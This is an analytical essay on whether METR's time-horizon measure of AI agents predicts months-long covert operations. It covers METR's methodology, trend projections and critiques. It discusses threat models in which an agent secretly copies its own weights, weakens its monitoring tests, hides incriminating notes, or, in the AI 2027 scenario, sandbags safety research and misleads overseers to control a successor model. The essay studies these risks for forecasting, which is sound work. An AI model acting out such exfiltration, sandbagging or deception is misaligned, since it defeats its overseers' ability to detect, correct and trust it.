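# Whether AI task time-horizon measurements predict months-long covert operations

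## What the time horizon measures and what a covert operation adds

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it use tools and act over many steps. An agent's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do them. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates the capabilities of AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025 and has since plotted it for successive models. The horizon rises from two seconds for GPT-2, a 2019 model, to about 16 hours in 2026. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

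People also use the measure in debates about catastrophic risk. Some accounts of misaligned AI (AI with aims its developers did not intend) include steps that would take weeks or months and would fail if anybody noticed them. For instance, an agent working inside a company might gradually copy its own model's files to outside servers, or quietly weaken the tests meant to catch it. If time horizons reach a month within a few years, such operations might become feasible at about the same time. Whether that inference is sound depends first on how METR calculates time horizons.

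### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR's method starts with a suite of tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which introduced the method, used 170 of them: 97 from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take people between a minute and 30 hours; seven eight-hour machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench; and 66 single-step items that take a few seconds each. One of the shortest tasks is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A 56-minute task is to write a Python script that converts data files from one format to another, inferring the rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster without breaking it. In January 2026, METR expanded the suite to 228 tasks in a version called TH1.1 (METR, 2026). Every task has written instructions and a program that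 scores the result.

METR then times people as they attempt the tasks. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to work as fast as they can. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. David Rein, a co-author of the paper, explains in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, an interview on the AXRP podcast, that METR uses the geometric mean because some people take much longer than others and would dominate an ordinary average. Where METR has no usable human times, it uses an expert's estimate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that this applies to 29% of the tasks in TH1.1.

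Agents attempt the same tasks on their own. Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times on each task, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a current practice of six runs. Each run counts as either a success or a failure, so for tasks with a graded score METR sets a pass mark at the level of human performance. Reviewers also look for runs in which the agent gamed the scoring program instead of doing the work.

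All this yields, for each agent, a cloud of points: human time along one axis, success rate along the other. Through the cloud METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks towards near-certain failure on very long ones:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the time a task takes a human, p is the agent's predicted chance of success on it, and h and β come from the fit. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

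Suppose three engineers finish a task in one, two and four hours, and a fourth gives up. The geometric mean of the three successful times is two hours, so the task enters the data at t = 2 hours. An agent succeeds in three of its six runs, which adds a point at two hours and 50%. Suppose also that the fit over the whole suite gives a 50% horizon of h = 2 hours and, with logarithms to base 2, β = 0.6. The curve then predicts success on 65% of attempts at one-hour tasks, 35% at four hours and 23% at eight. The agent's 80% time horizon is about 24 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. This is consistent with Kwa and colleagues, who found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

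Nguyen and Fithian give a general definition of the time horizon. Let p(t) be an agent's average success rate on tasks that take humans time t, drawn from some distribution of tasks. For any success rate q, the q-time horizon is the value of t at which p(t) = q. The definition requires p(t) to fall steadily as t rises; otherwise there might be several such values or none. An agent's time horizon is also defined only relative to a particular distribution of tasks.

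On AXRP, the interviewer Daniel Filan pointed out that timing only the people who succeed at a task can understate real differences in difficulty. Multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand and solving a simple differential equation may take about equally long for the people who can do each, but far fewer people can solve the equation. Rein accepted this description but defended using human time, because other benchmarks already track how rare the necessary expertise is, and models that solve olympiad problems have still failed at mundane errands. He hoped that human time, with expertise factored out, would more closely track the number of actions a task requires, and so "something like agency", though he did not want to over-claim. This matters for covert operations because a month-long operation seems to require very many actions in sequence.

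### What the figure does not mean

METR's most basic warning about the time horizon is that it measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can run unattended. The formula doesn't include the agent's working time, and agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. In a later note for METR, one of the paper's main authors describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an agent can replace with a 50% success rate. An agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a task that takes a person two hours in twenty minutes, and an agent that runs for a week may not have a long horizon.

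The time horizon compares agents with people who are new to a project. METR writes its tasks to be self-contained, so that neither people nor agents need background knowledge of a project, and it advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelance contractor two hours. On a small set of repairs to METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. The agents succeeded as often as the contractors' times would predict, but less often than the maintainers' times would predict.

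An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours may have a near-certain chance of success on some two-hour tasks and almost none on others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 50% therefore largely reflects which tasks an agent can do, and a forecaster can't tell from the horizon alone whether a particular task is one of them.

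Task length also has a restricted meaning. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. The time horizon is measured mainly on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In other fields, METR found similar exponential growth but different absolute horizons. Those for work with a visual computer interface were 40 to 100 times shorter.

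Kwa and colleagues count one month as 167 working hours, a twelfth of a 2,000-hour working year, rather than the roughly 730 hours in a calendar month. An AI with a "one-month time horizon" therefore has a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a capable newcomer about a month of full-time work.

The arithmetic makes such a task seem better defined than it is. In the note, the METR author calls speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught", since METR's tasks are self-contained while most month-long human projects involve working with others. The author asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace a person who gets the usual feedback from a manager, or a person who gets none. The definition doesn't settle this, because no task in the suite includes back-and-forth with a human. A covert operation would be the second case, because the agent must hide from the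 people who would normally give it feedback.

### What a covert operation adds

A covert operation here means a step in an AI catastrophe scenario that fails if the people responsible for the AI discover it before it is complete. Self-replication and adaptation outside human control, which Kwa and colleagues list among the dangerous things a sufficiently capable AI could do, would probably include such steps. A covert operation may involve much ordinary technical work of the sort METR tests, but it also has three further requirements.

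METR's program scores the product at the end of a run, regardless of how conspicuous the agent was along the way. A covert operation must also stay secret, so its chance of success is the chance that the work gets done multiplied by the chance that, if it does, nobody has found out by then. A time horizon bears only on the first factor. Secrecy can also make the work itself harder to complete, because an agent in hiding may have to avoid the quickest method, do without help, and forgo computing resources that it would have to account for. METR's tasks contain little that resembles this. The critical essay *Against the METR graph*, by Witkin, quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones, according to which no task involves interaction with other autonomous agents, few involve a scarce resource, and very few are punishing. The closest the original suite comes to including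 an opponent is five tasks that require code able to withstand an adversary.

An operation that lasts months will also outlast any single run of the agent. In METR's evaluations, an agent works in one continuous session until it finishes the task or reaches a limit on time or text. When a session ends, the agent keeps only what it or someone else has stored outside its context, which is the text the model can consider at one time. A person on a month-long project remembers the previous day's work, but an agent would have to find a record of its plan, what it has already done, and any false accounts it has given and to whom. It would also need some reason to resume the plan. Notes detailed enough to guide its next session would also be detailed enough to incriminate it, so its need for memory conflicts with its need for secrecy.

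In METR's picture of a long task, the environment exposes the agent's errors, since a faulty repair makes the program crash or a test fail. A covert operation can also involve errors that give no signal when the agent makes them and show up late or never. The agent might copy a file that turns out two months later to be corrupt, or leave an entry in a log it did not know existed. Someone doing honest work can ask a colleague to check it. An agent hiding its work from its overseers cannot ask them, and the first sign of some mistakes would be getting caught. To recover from such errors, the agent would have to look for them without being prompted and fix them without leaving new traces.

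Any long project, covert or not, needs memory and self-correction, so evidence from honest projects is directly relevant to both. Secrecy is harder to study because fewer honest projects require it.

### Level and trend

The question whether time horizons predict covert operations is really two questions, and an answer to one does not settle the other.

One question is whether the level of the time horizon carries over to covert work. If an agent has a time horizon of 167 hours on METR's tasks, does it have roughly even odds of completing a covert step that contains 167 hours of skilled work? This is a question of construct validity, or whether a measurement captures the ability it is supposed to stand for. Nguyen and Fithian argue that the construct validity of time horizons depends on how closely the time a task takes humans tracks its difficulty for an AI. The three added demands matter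 because each might make a covert step much harder for an agent than honest work of the same length.

Even if agents are far worse at covert work than their time horizons suggest, their ability at it might grow at the same pace. One could measure a "covert horizon" by applying METR's method to a suite of covert tasks. If the ordinary horizon stayed eight times as long as the covert one, the covert horizon would reach any given length three doublings later. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, which would make the delay about 21 months. A faster trend would shorten it in proportion. Even a constant ratio of 100 would mean a delay of fewer than seven doublings.

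METR estimates each agent's time horizon without using dates, then fits a line to the logarithms of the horizons against the models' release dates. Multiplying all the horizons by the same factor therefore moves the line up or down without changing its slope. Kwa and colleagues put more trust in the slope than in any particular model's horizon, because a task suite that is too easy or too hard distorts all the models' horizons together. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time, which the slope determines, changed by less than 10% in every variant of the analysis.

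That robustness applies to the slope on METR's own kind of task and does not show that k is constant. If developers improved their models faster at scored software problems than at staying hidden or noticing silent mistakes, k would grow, and the delay would lengthen with every doubling of the ordinary horizon. If k shrank, covert ability would catch up sooner than a fixed delay implies. A single measurement of covert ability, however careful, could establish only one agent's level at one date. To learn about the trend, researchers would have to test several generations of agents on the same covert tasks.

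## Conceptual analysis: whether a months-long operation is a months-long task

"Months" can refer to the amount of work in an operation or to how long it lasts. METR's time horizon measures work, in the hours a skilled person would need. Scenarios of AI catastrophe usually give dates, so their months are calendar time. Either quantity can be far larger than the other, so a forecaster who compares a one-month horizon with a one-month scenario step may be confusing work with calendar time.

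### Human time and calendar time

Suppose an agent has to make six small changes to a company's software, each less than two hours' work for a person, and can make only one a month. The operation lasts about six months but involves about ten hours of work.

Suppose an operation contains a person-year of work, or 2,000 hours, and the agent works five times as fast as a person. If the work divides evenly among 100 copies of the agent, each copy does what would take a person 20 hours, and they all finish in four. If the work can't be divided, a single copy running around the clock needs 400 hours, or about 17 days. Both versions take less than three weeks, but the undivided one requires a time horizon a hundred times longer.

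*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025, describes Chinese intelligence stealing the files of a leading American model. The active part of the theft takes less than two hours, but it succeeds because human spies have spent years working their way into the company. Russia tries at about the same time and fails because it started too late, and more skill during the attempt would not have made up for the missing years.

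The table crosses the two quantities and notes what a time horizon can tell a forecaster in each case.

| | About ten hours of work | About a person-year of work |
|---|---|---|
| Over within days | The horizon is most informative here, because the work lies within the range METR can measure. It leaves out secrecy. | If the work divides, the horizon has to cover only the longest piece that cannot be divided. If it does not, the horizon has to reach 2,000 hours, far beyond any reliable measurement. |
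| Lasts for months | The horizon covers the work but not the waiting, the resuming of the plan or the months of exposure. | The forecaster needs to know how far the work divides, and also how well the agent can wait, resume and stay hidden. |

The lower left case is the easiest to misjudge. An agent may already be able to do every hour of the work but still be unable to carry out the operation, because it has to pick up the plan again each month and its risk of discovery grows with calendar time. *AI 2027* allows for this gap. Early in the story, a safety team finds that a model called Agent-2 could probably break into servers, copy itself and evade detection if it escaped. *AI 2027* adds that how well it would do "as weeks roll by is unknown and in doubt".

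### A worked example: steering a successor model

*AI 2027* also describes a covert operation by an AI, which runs from September to November 2027. A fictional company, OpenBrain, relies on a model called Agent-4 for most of its research. Agent-4 has acquired aims that OpenBrain did not intend, including gaining influence and avoiding shutdown. Its job includes designing the next model, Agent-5, to follow OpenBrain's written rules of conduct, but it plans to make Agent-5 serve Agent-4 instead.

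OpenBrain finds some evidence of this. An older model, Agent-3, monitors Agent-4 and finds that adding random noise to copies of it improves their results on some safety research, as if they had been doing it badly on purpose. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also suggest that it thinks about deception and takeover surprisingly often. The safety team writes a memo, and a whistleblower leaks it to the press. A joint committee of company and government officials then votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, because the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is only two months behind. Hasty retraining makes the warning signs disappear. In the version of the story that follows from this vote, Agent-4 continues more cautiously, and OpenBrain deploys Agent-5 in November.

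The next table divides the operation into parts. *AI 2027* gives the dates and the observers, but it doesn't say how long each part would take a human, so those times are rough estimates. The entries on feedback and memory are inferences from the story.

| Part of the operation | Human time | Calendar time | Feedback to Agent-4 | What it must remember | Observers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appear safe in tests | Minutes to hours per test | September onwards | Little, since testers can keep suspicions to themselves | How it has behaved in other tests | Agent-3, safety team |
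| Do selected safety research badly | Hours to days per project | September onwards | Little on whether the poor results look natural | Which results it has held back | Agent-3, safety team |
| Keep its position during the investigation | Hours to days | Some weeks, mainly in October | Some, from the leak and the vote | What the overseers already know | Safety team, committee, Congress, press |
| Find out how to set Agent-5's goals | Many person-years | October to November | Plenty from experiments on small models, less on the finished one | A large body of research findings | Weaker AIs that understand some of the research |
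| Explain the research misleadingly | Minutes to hours per question | October to November | Some, from further questions | Every earlier explanation | Safety team |
| Get Agent-5 into use | Days to weeks | November | Clear, since OpenBrain either deploys it or does not | What it has claimed about Agent-5 | Company leadership |

Only the research on Agent-5's goals amounts to years of human work. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at 50 to 60 times human thinking speed, so each copy does roughly a decade of thinking in ten weeks. Even so, the copies speed up algorithmic progress only about fiftyfold, because they have to wait for computing power to run their experiments. The calendar time this research takes therefore depends heavily on OpenBrain's hardware.

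The research is also the part that most resembles METR's tasks. Designing Agent-5 is Agent-4's official job, and OpenBrain provides the computers and the experimental results. Agent-4 can work on the design openly, though it has to hide what the design is for. An operation carried out through an assigned project avoids much of the difficulty that secrecy would otherwise add to the technical work, so a long time horizon would be real evidence about whether an agent could do it. *AI 2027* uses METR's trend to help forecast when AI will automate coding. It says that if the trend kept speeding up, by March 2027 AIs could be 80% reliable at software tasks that take people years. This forecast doesn't cover how well the AIs could hide what they were doing.

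The other parts involve much less work, yet the operation nearly fails in one of them. Agent-4 can do safety research badly on purpose, but it does not foresee that noise will improve its scores. This is an unobserved error, and a longer time horizon would not obviously have prevented it.

A committee then votes to keep using Agent-4. If two of the six members in the majority had voted the other way, OpenBrain would have stopped using it. No measure of Agent-4's abilities could have predicted the vote, which depended on fear of a Chinese rival. The episode also complicates the definition of a covert operation as one that fails if the overseers discover it, because overseers can find strong evidence and still decide not to act.

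AI 2027 assumes that Agent-4 reasons and stores long-term memories in strings of numbers that people cannot read. Memory is therefore less of a problem for it than for present agents, and its notes don't incriminate it. AI 2027 states that if AIs that automate research still reason in mostly faithful English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". It also compares forecasting the strategy of such capable systems to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. The scenario illustrates what a covert step might consist of, but it is not evidence that one would succeed.

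### Whether long work is a series of short tasks

Whether Agent-4's research requires a horizon of years depends on whether someone could do it in shorter pieces. *How likely is dangerous AI in the short term?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, instead estimates the required horizon from total labour. It argues that causing a catastrophe, defined as at least 100 million deaths, would take many decades of skilled human work. It uses one working year as a cautious lower bound, so an AI would need a time horizon of at least 2,000 hours. The best horizon at the time was two hours, so reaching 2,000 would take about ten doublings, or five years at two doublings a year. Starting from METR's 2026 figure of about 16 hours, it would take seven doublings.

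A commenter on the post agreed that a catastrophe would take more than a year of labour but rejected the inference. AIs can already do some jobs that would take a person more than a year, such as writing a billion words of fiction, which would take 500 working years at a thousand words an hour. But no single story requires a long horizon. The commenter proposed looking at a task's "irreducible time horizon", meaning the length of the most demanding piece that cannot be broken up. The commenter did not think it obvious that a catastrophe involves an irreducible piece a year long, or that such pieces exist. On this view, the first AIs with reliable one-month horizons would probably be no more limited by the length of a task than people are. The commenter thought it unlikely but possible that this would already be true at one week.

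This is the strongest case for extrapolating from horizons of a month to operations of many months, but it is about reliable horizons, whereas METR's headline figure is for a 50% chance of success. The commenter also told another user that they meant something closer to an AI's "true" time horizon than to METR's measurement, though the claim seemed plausible for well-specified AI research too.

The argument is appealing because of how people work. One commenter on AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's 2025 post *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* described doing long tasks as a series of small ones, none of which takes as long as a day. Deciding what to do next is another small task. A team of agents that could handle each small task might therefore suddenly become capable of much longer projects. Some month-long projects may even be easier to divide than a day's work.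 Someone writing a simple game in a day makes a hundred small decisions that affect one another, while a month-long project often has parts that a design document can separate.

Another commenter replied that an agent may be able to do every component of a task without knowing what the components are. The first answered that managers split up projects for their staff, and that this is also a fairly short task. But a manager's hour of planning may draw on months of familiarity with the project. METR times people who are new to the work, and contractors took many times longer than maintainers to make the same software repairs. A newcomer might need weeks to learn enough to choose the next step in an hour. By METR's measure, choosing the next step well could therefore be one of the longest tasks in the project.

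Greenblatt thinks that length eventually stops mattering, but later than the more optimistic version of the argument requires. He thinks people use the same skills for projects of a few months as for projects of a few years, but need more than the skills that suffice for a day or a week. For AIs, he expects length to stop mattering at longer tasks than it does for people. He also expects time horizons to become less clearly meaningful once AIs complete one-month tasks with 80% reliability, because it will be harder to predict from them what AIs can do in practice. If he is right, the measure becomes less informative at about the length where forecasters of months-long operations would most like to use it.

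AIs may also fail at long tasks differently from people. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* describes an early Claude model playing Pokémon. It wandered for hours through levels that a person would finish in minutes, and often seemed to forget where it was. People usually do better on a hard task if they have more time, but extra time did not help AIs with tasks beyond their horizon. The example shows why an agent that can handle each piece of a project might still fail to make progress on the whole, though it shows little about the abilities of current agents, which are far more capable.

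Secrecy can increase the irreducible length of a task, a difficulty that these discussions mostly leave out. One way to test whether a task divides is to imagine a relay of workers, each of whom stays for a week and then hands over to a stranger. If the relay can finish a year-long project without an absurd amount of extra labour, the project needs a horizon of about a week. The workers depend on their handover notes, and in a covert operation those notes are evidence. A project that would pass the test with a shared plan and a list of open problems might therefore fail it when done in secret, because nobody dares to write those things down.

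The best reply is that an agent doesn't need to hide everything. Agents absorb written material quickly, and one that works on an assigned project can keep most of what it needs in ordinary project files. For example, Agent-4's findings about how to shape a model's goals would look the same whichever goals it meant to install. If every copy of the model has the same aims, the part that must stay secret might be a few sentences that the model could work out again in each new session. Whether agents can consistently pursue a plan without writing it down is an empirical question that the idea of decomposition doesn't settle.

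### What METR's definition leaves open

METR does not count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, and it treats a search through a ten-million-word text the same way. This supports part of the decomposition argument, because an operation made up of a thousand separate one-hour jobs doesn't require a thousand-hour horizon. But success at a thousand short jobs doesn't show that an agent could do a long one.

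An opponent of extrapolation can answer that the parts of a covert operation are rarely separate. Each of Agent-4's misleading explanations takes minutes, but it must agree with all the previous ones, so a newcomer could not write the fiftieth without knowing the first 49. This resembles METR's example of a long task, in which each repair makes sense only in light of earlier ones. The objection is correct, but fifty linked explanations of half an hour each still add up to 25 hours of human time, not months. They may be very hard for 25 hours' work, because Agent-4 would have to remain consistent in front of suspicious people over many weeks.

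Thomas Kwa is the METR author who called speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught", in remarks he also posted on a forum as *Thomas Kwa's Shortform*. In the version that METR published, he stands by the long-run trend and its extrapolation to a 167-hour horizon in 2030, which he counts among the most important numbers in the original paper. But he considers it fraught to speculate about the effects of such a horizon, partly because nobody has precisely defined the range of tasks from which METR draws its suite. Different reasonable ways of extending the suite to longer tasks could therefore produce quite different trends.

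Human task length is also hard to define for work this long. *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential?*, another forum post, observes that people very rarely seem to do months of software work without outside feedback, and that much of the work happens in teams. Once other people contribute to a task, it is unclear what its length means. To give a months-long covert operation a human time in METR's sense, researchers would have to time skilled newcomers who worked for months without help or correction while hiding from the people around them. Without such measurements, "a three-month covert task" has no settled length on METR's scale, and even a perfectly measured three-month horizon would not determine an agent's odds of completing one.

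A defender of the measure can reply that researchers don't need to time the whole operation if none of its indivisible pieces takes longer than a few weeks, because they can time the pieces instead. This reply works for the technical parts but is weaker for parts whose difficulty has little to do with how long they take.

*The "Length" of "Horizons"*, a critical essay from 2025, expands on this last point. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory, and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it makes little sense to call Amundsen's achievement three-fifths as hard. Tasks can be hard because they require physical effort, computation or persuasion, and the essay doubts that hours can serve as a common unit for all of these. Deceiving a safety team for an afternoon might be harder or easier for an agent than a month of programming, and the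 time each task takes a human would not show which.

A commenter replied that METR's trend is an empirical regularity and needs no theory of difficulty to justify it. AI developers likewise rely on the finding that larger training runs predictably reduce a model's prediction error, although nobody has derived from first principles why lower error should improve so many abilities. The essay concedes that a measure can be useful without corresponding to anything fundamental. But an empirical regularity is mainly a guide to cases like those it was observed in, and METR's suite contains no months-long tasks and no overseers to deceive.

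Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI?* describes a similar gap for much shorter tasks, asking why AIs with time horizons of about an hour had not automated more of the ordinary work that takes people less than an hour, such as writing emails. People may have been slow to use the systems, but the example suggests that a time horizon measured on some tasks can fail to apply to others, even those well under that length.

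Another participant in the discussion of *The "Length" of "Horizons"* took METR's follow-up work in other fields as modest evidence that horizons double within months across many kinds of task. But this commenter thought one could learn approximately nothing from the results about how capable an AI would be at a given date at the things that worried the commenter most, such as taking over the world. That is a fair reading of the conceptual case too, though even the doubling trend may not hold for months-long tasks. Under Greenblatt's post, one commenter expected each doubling of the horizon to be in some sense easier than the last, but also thought that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, becomes harder as tasks lengthen. An AI learning from eight-month tasks might need more than two months to finish one attempt. The commenter did not say which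 effect would be stronger.

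## Measurements from the task suite: how far they reach towards months

The longest tasks in METR's published data take people about 30 hours, less than a fifth of a working month. Any claim about a one-month horizon is therefore an extrapolation from shorter tasks, and METR has the least evidence on the longest of these.

### The long end of the suite

In January 2026, METR updated its task suite from TH1.0 to TH1.1, raising the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31, compared with six of the 14 in TH1.0, and used estimates for the other 26.

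Measuring much longer tasks would take a great deal of skilled labour. METR typically has about four people attempt each task. At that rate, 30 tasks of one month each would take about 20,000 hours, or 10 person-years, and 30 tasks of six months each would take about 60 person-years. Some attempts would also fail, leaving fewer usable completion times.

Errors in the estimates matter more for the recent trend than for the long-run one. In his note on limitations for METR, Thomas Kwa passes on a warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham that if METR has systematically misjudged the length of its long tasks, it may also have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025. If those tasks really take people half as long as METR thinks, today's best horizon is eight hours instead of 16. Going from GPT-2's two-second horizon to 16 hours takes almost 15 doublings, so losing one barely changes the average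 pace. But going from the one-hour horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, to 16 hours takes only four, so losing one would lengthen the doubling time over that period by a third.

The table shows METR's January 2026 estimates for five models on both suites, in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Horizon on TH1.0 | Horizon on TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (late 2023 version) | 8.5 (4.0 to 16.1) | 3.6 (1.6 to 7.5) |
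| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28 to 94) | 60 (32 to 106) |
| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) |

Adding more long tasks reduced the uncertainty in the estimates. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper limit fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But the revision also raised GPT-5's measured horizon by 55% and lowered GPT-4's by 57%, although neither model had changed. (METR's explanations still quote 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, which matches the older suite.) METR says the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty and so reflect a slightly different trend. If a modest revision of the suite can change the estimates this much, extending it to tasks ten times as long could change them much more.

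The intervals widened again with the next generation of models. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". To put an upper limit on a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and Claude Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest tasks in the suite.

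Running an agent several times on each task does little to make up for the shortage of long tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that an agent got the same result on every attempt at a task in 83% of cases. Given METR's fitted success rates, the figure would be about 60% if the runs were independent. METR therefore learns much less from repeated runs on one long task than from single runs on several different ones. In *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 forum post, the pseudonymous shash42 makes the related complaint that a model can gain a lot of measured horizon by succeeding on a few of the longest tasks, whether through luck or because its training happened to suit them.

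The analyst's choices also matter more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes an error in regularisation, a penalty that keeps fitted curves from becoming too extreme. Correcting it in March lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on those of earlier models. The January figures for the newest models in the table are therefore probably somewhat high.

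METR has since tried to measure longer time horizons. Its November 2026 update is Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added tasks estimated to take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended work. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, though models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. Longer tasks make it easier to tell strong models apart, but Cunningham's warning still applies to the extent that METR estimated their human completion times instead of measuring them.

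### From 16 hours to a month, and to six months

The TH1.1 chart ends with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added in May 2026. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, an article in the newsletter Faster, Please!, puts the result at roughly 16 hours and repeats METR's caution about noise at that level. The number of doublings from there to a working month of 167 hours is

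log₂(167 / 16) ≈ 3.4

and to six working months, or about 1,000 hours, it is 6.0.

METR has published several doubling times, and the choice among them changes the projected date of months-long time horizons by a year or more. The next table starts from May 2026 and assumes that each doubling time stays constant.

| Doubling time | Basis | One-month horizon | Six-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
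| 2.9 months (89 days) | TH1.1, models since 2024 | March 2027 | October 2027 |
| 3.6 months (109 days) | TH1.0, models since 2024 | May 2027 | February 2028 |
| 4.3 months (131 days) | TH1.1, models since 2023 | July 2027 | June 2028 |
| 7 months | Kwa and colleagues, models from 2019 to 2025 | April 2028 | October 2029 |

Even the slowest pace gives a one-month horizon about two years before 2030, the date METR originally extrapolated, because models have since improved faster than the seven-month doubling trend. Newsroom America describes the earlier chart as showing a doubling every four months, which is close to the pace in the third row.

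The seven-month doubling time looks more secure than it is. TH1.0 and TH1.1 both give 196 days for the period since 2019, but METR reused its old results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of retesting them on the new suite, so the two trend lines share their first three points. METR can compare the suites more directly on models since 2023, for which TH1.0 gives a doubling time of 165 days (interval 129 to 211) and TH1.1 gives 131 days (interval 107 to 161). For models since 2024, METR gives no interval, and the estimate uses data from only a short period.

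Using a newer starting value moves the dates in the table by about three months at most. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports an estimate by Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that the most capable available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Naam doesn't give the success rate, but it is probably 50%, since METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview was only four hours. If the horizon is 35 hours in November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches one month in July 2027 and six months in spring 2028. If it doubles every seven months, it reaches those lengths in March 2028 and September 2029.

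This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because Todd inferred the horizon from Anthropic's index of general capability instead of timing an agent on 35-hour tasks. Such conversions use the relation between index scores and horizons among models METR has tested, so they already assume that the relation continues beyond the reliable range.

The uncertainty about any one model's horizon has a larger effect. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours, spans 3.7 doublings, which is more than it takes to get from 16 hours to a month. That corresponds to 13 months of progress at 3.6 months per doubling, and more than two years at seven months per doubling. Requiring an 80% chance of success instead of even odds lowers the starting point from 16 hours to four. This adds two doublings, which take seven months at the faster pace and 14 at the slower.

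The pace might also change. Naam reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's internal capability index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. METR judged that AI-assisted research probably accounted for most of the acceleration, but the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of it. Better models might shorten the doubling time further if AI-assisted research is the main cause, whereas the pace depends on whether budgets can keep growing if the main cause is spending.

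Kwa thinks there is a good argument that horizons will eventually grow faster than exponentially, since an AI that could do everything people can would have no limit on the length of its tasks. The AI Futures Project's timeline model includes a parameter for how much easier or harder each doubling is than the last. Kwa notes that changing this parameter alone can move the arrival of an AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data for choosing its value. The dates in the table are best read as assuming that the current trend continues.

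### What a doubling of human time means for an AI

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on the 228 tasks of TH1.1, using results from 26 AIs. In their simpler model, the chance p that an AI completes a task of human time t is given by

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂ t)

Here α is the AI's ability, β is a slope that all the AIs share, and f converts human time into difficulty. METR's approach amounts to making f a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian instead used a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces. They let the data determine its shape, requiring only that it never fall as tasks get longer.

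The resulting curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A typical half-hour task in the suite is barely harder for an AI than a typical two-minute one. An increase in an AI's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore reflects much less improvement than an increase from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains on METR's chart.

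Their fuller model also allows for tasks that are unusually hard or easy for their length. It calculates each task's difficulty by adding the value of f for its human time, a deviation shared by its family of similar tasks, and a deviation of its own. To check the models, Nguyen and Fithian fitted them to four fifths of the 79 task families, predicted the results on the remaining fifth, and repeated this for each fifth in turn. Both models scored better on average than a straight-line version on all 12 accuracy measures. Most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest AIs, the different methods gave nearly the same curves, so the analysis doesn't overturn the recent horizons. Nguyen and Fithian also don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

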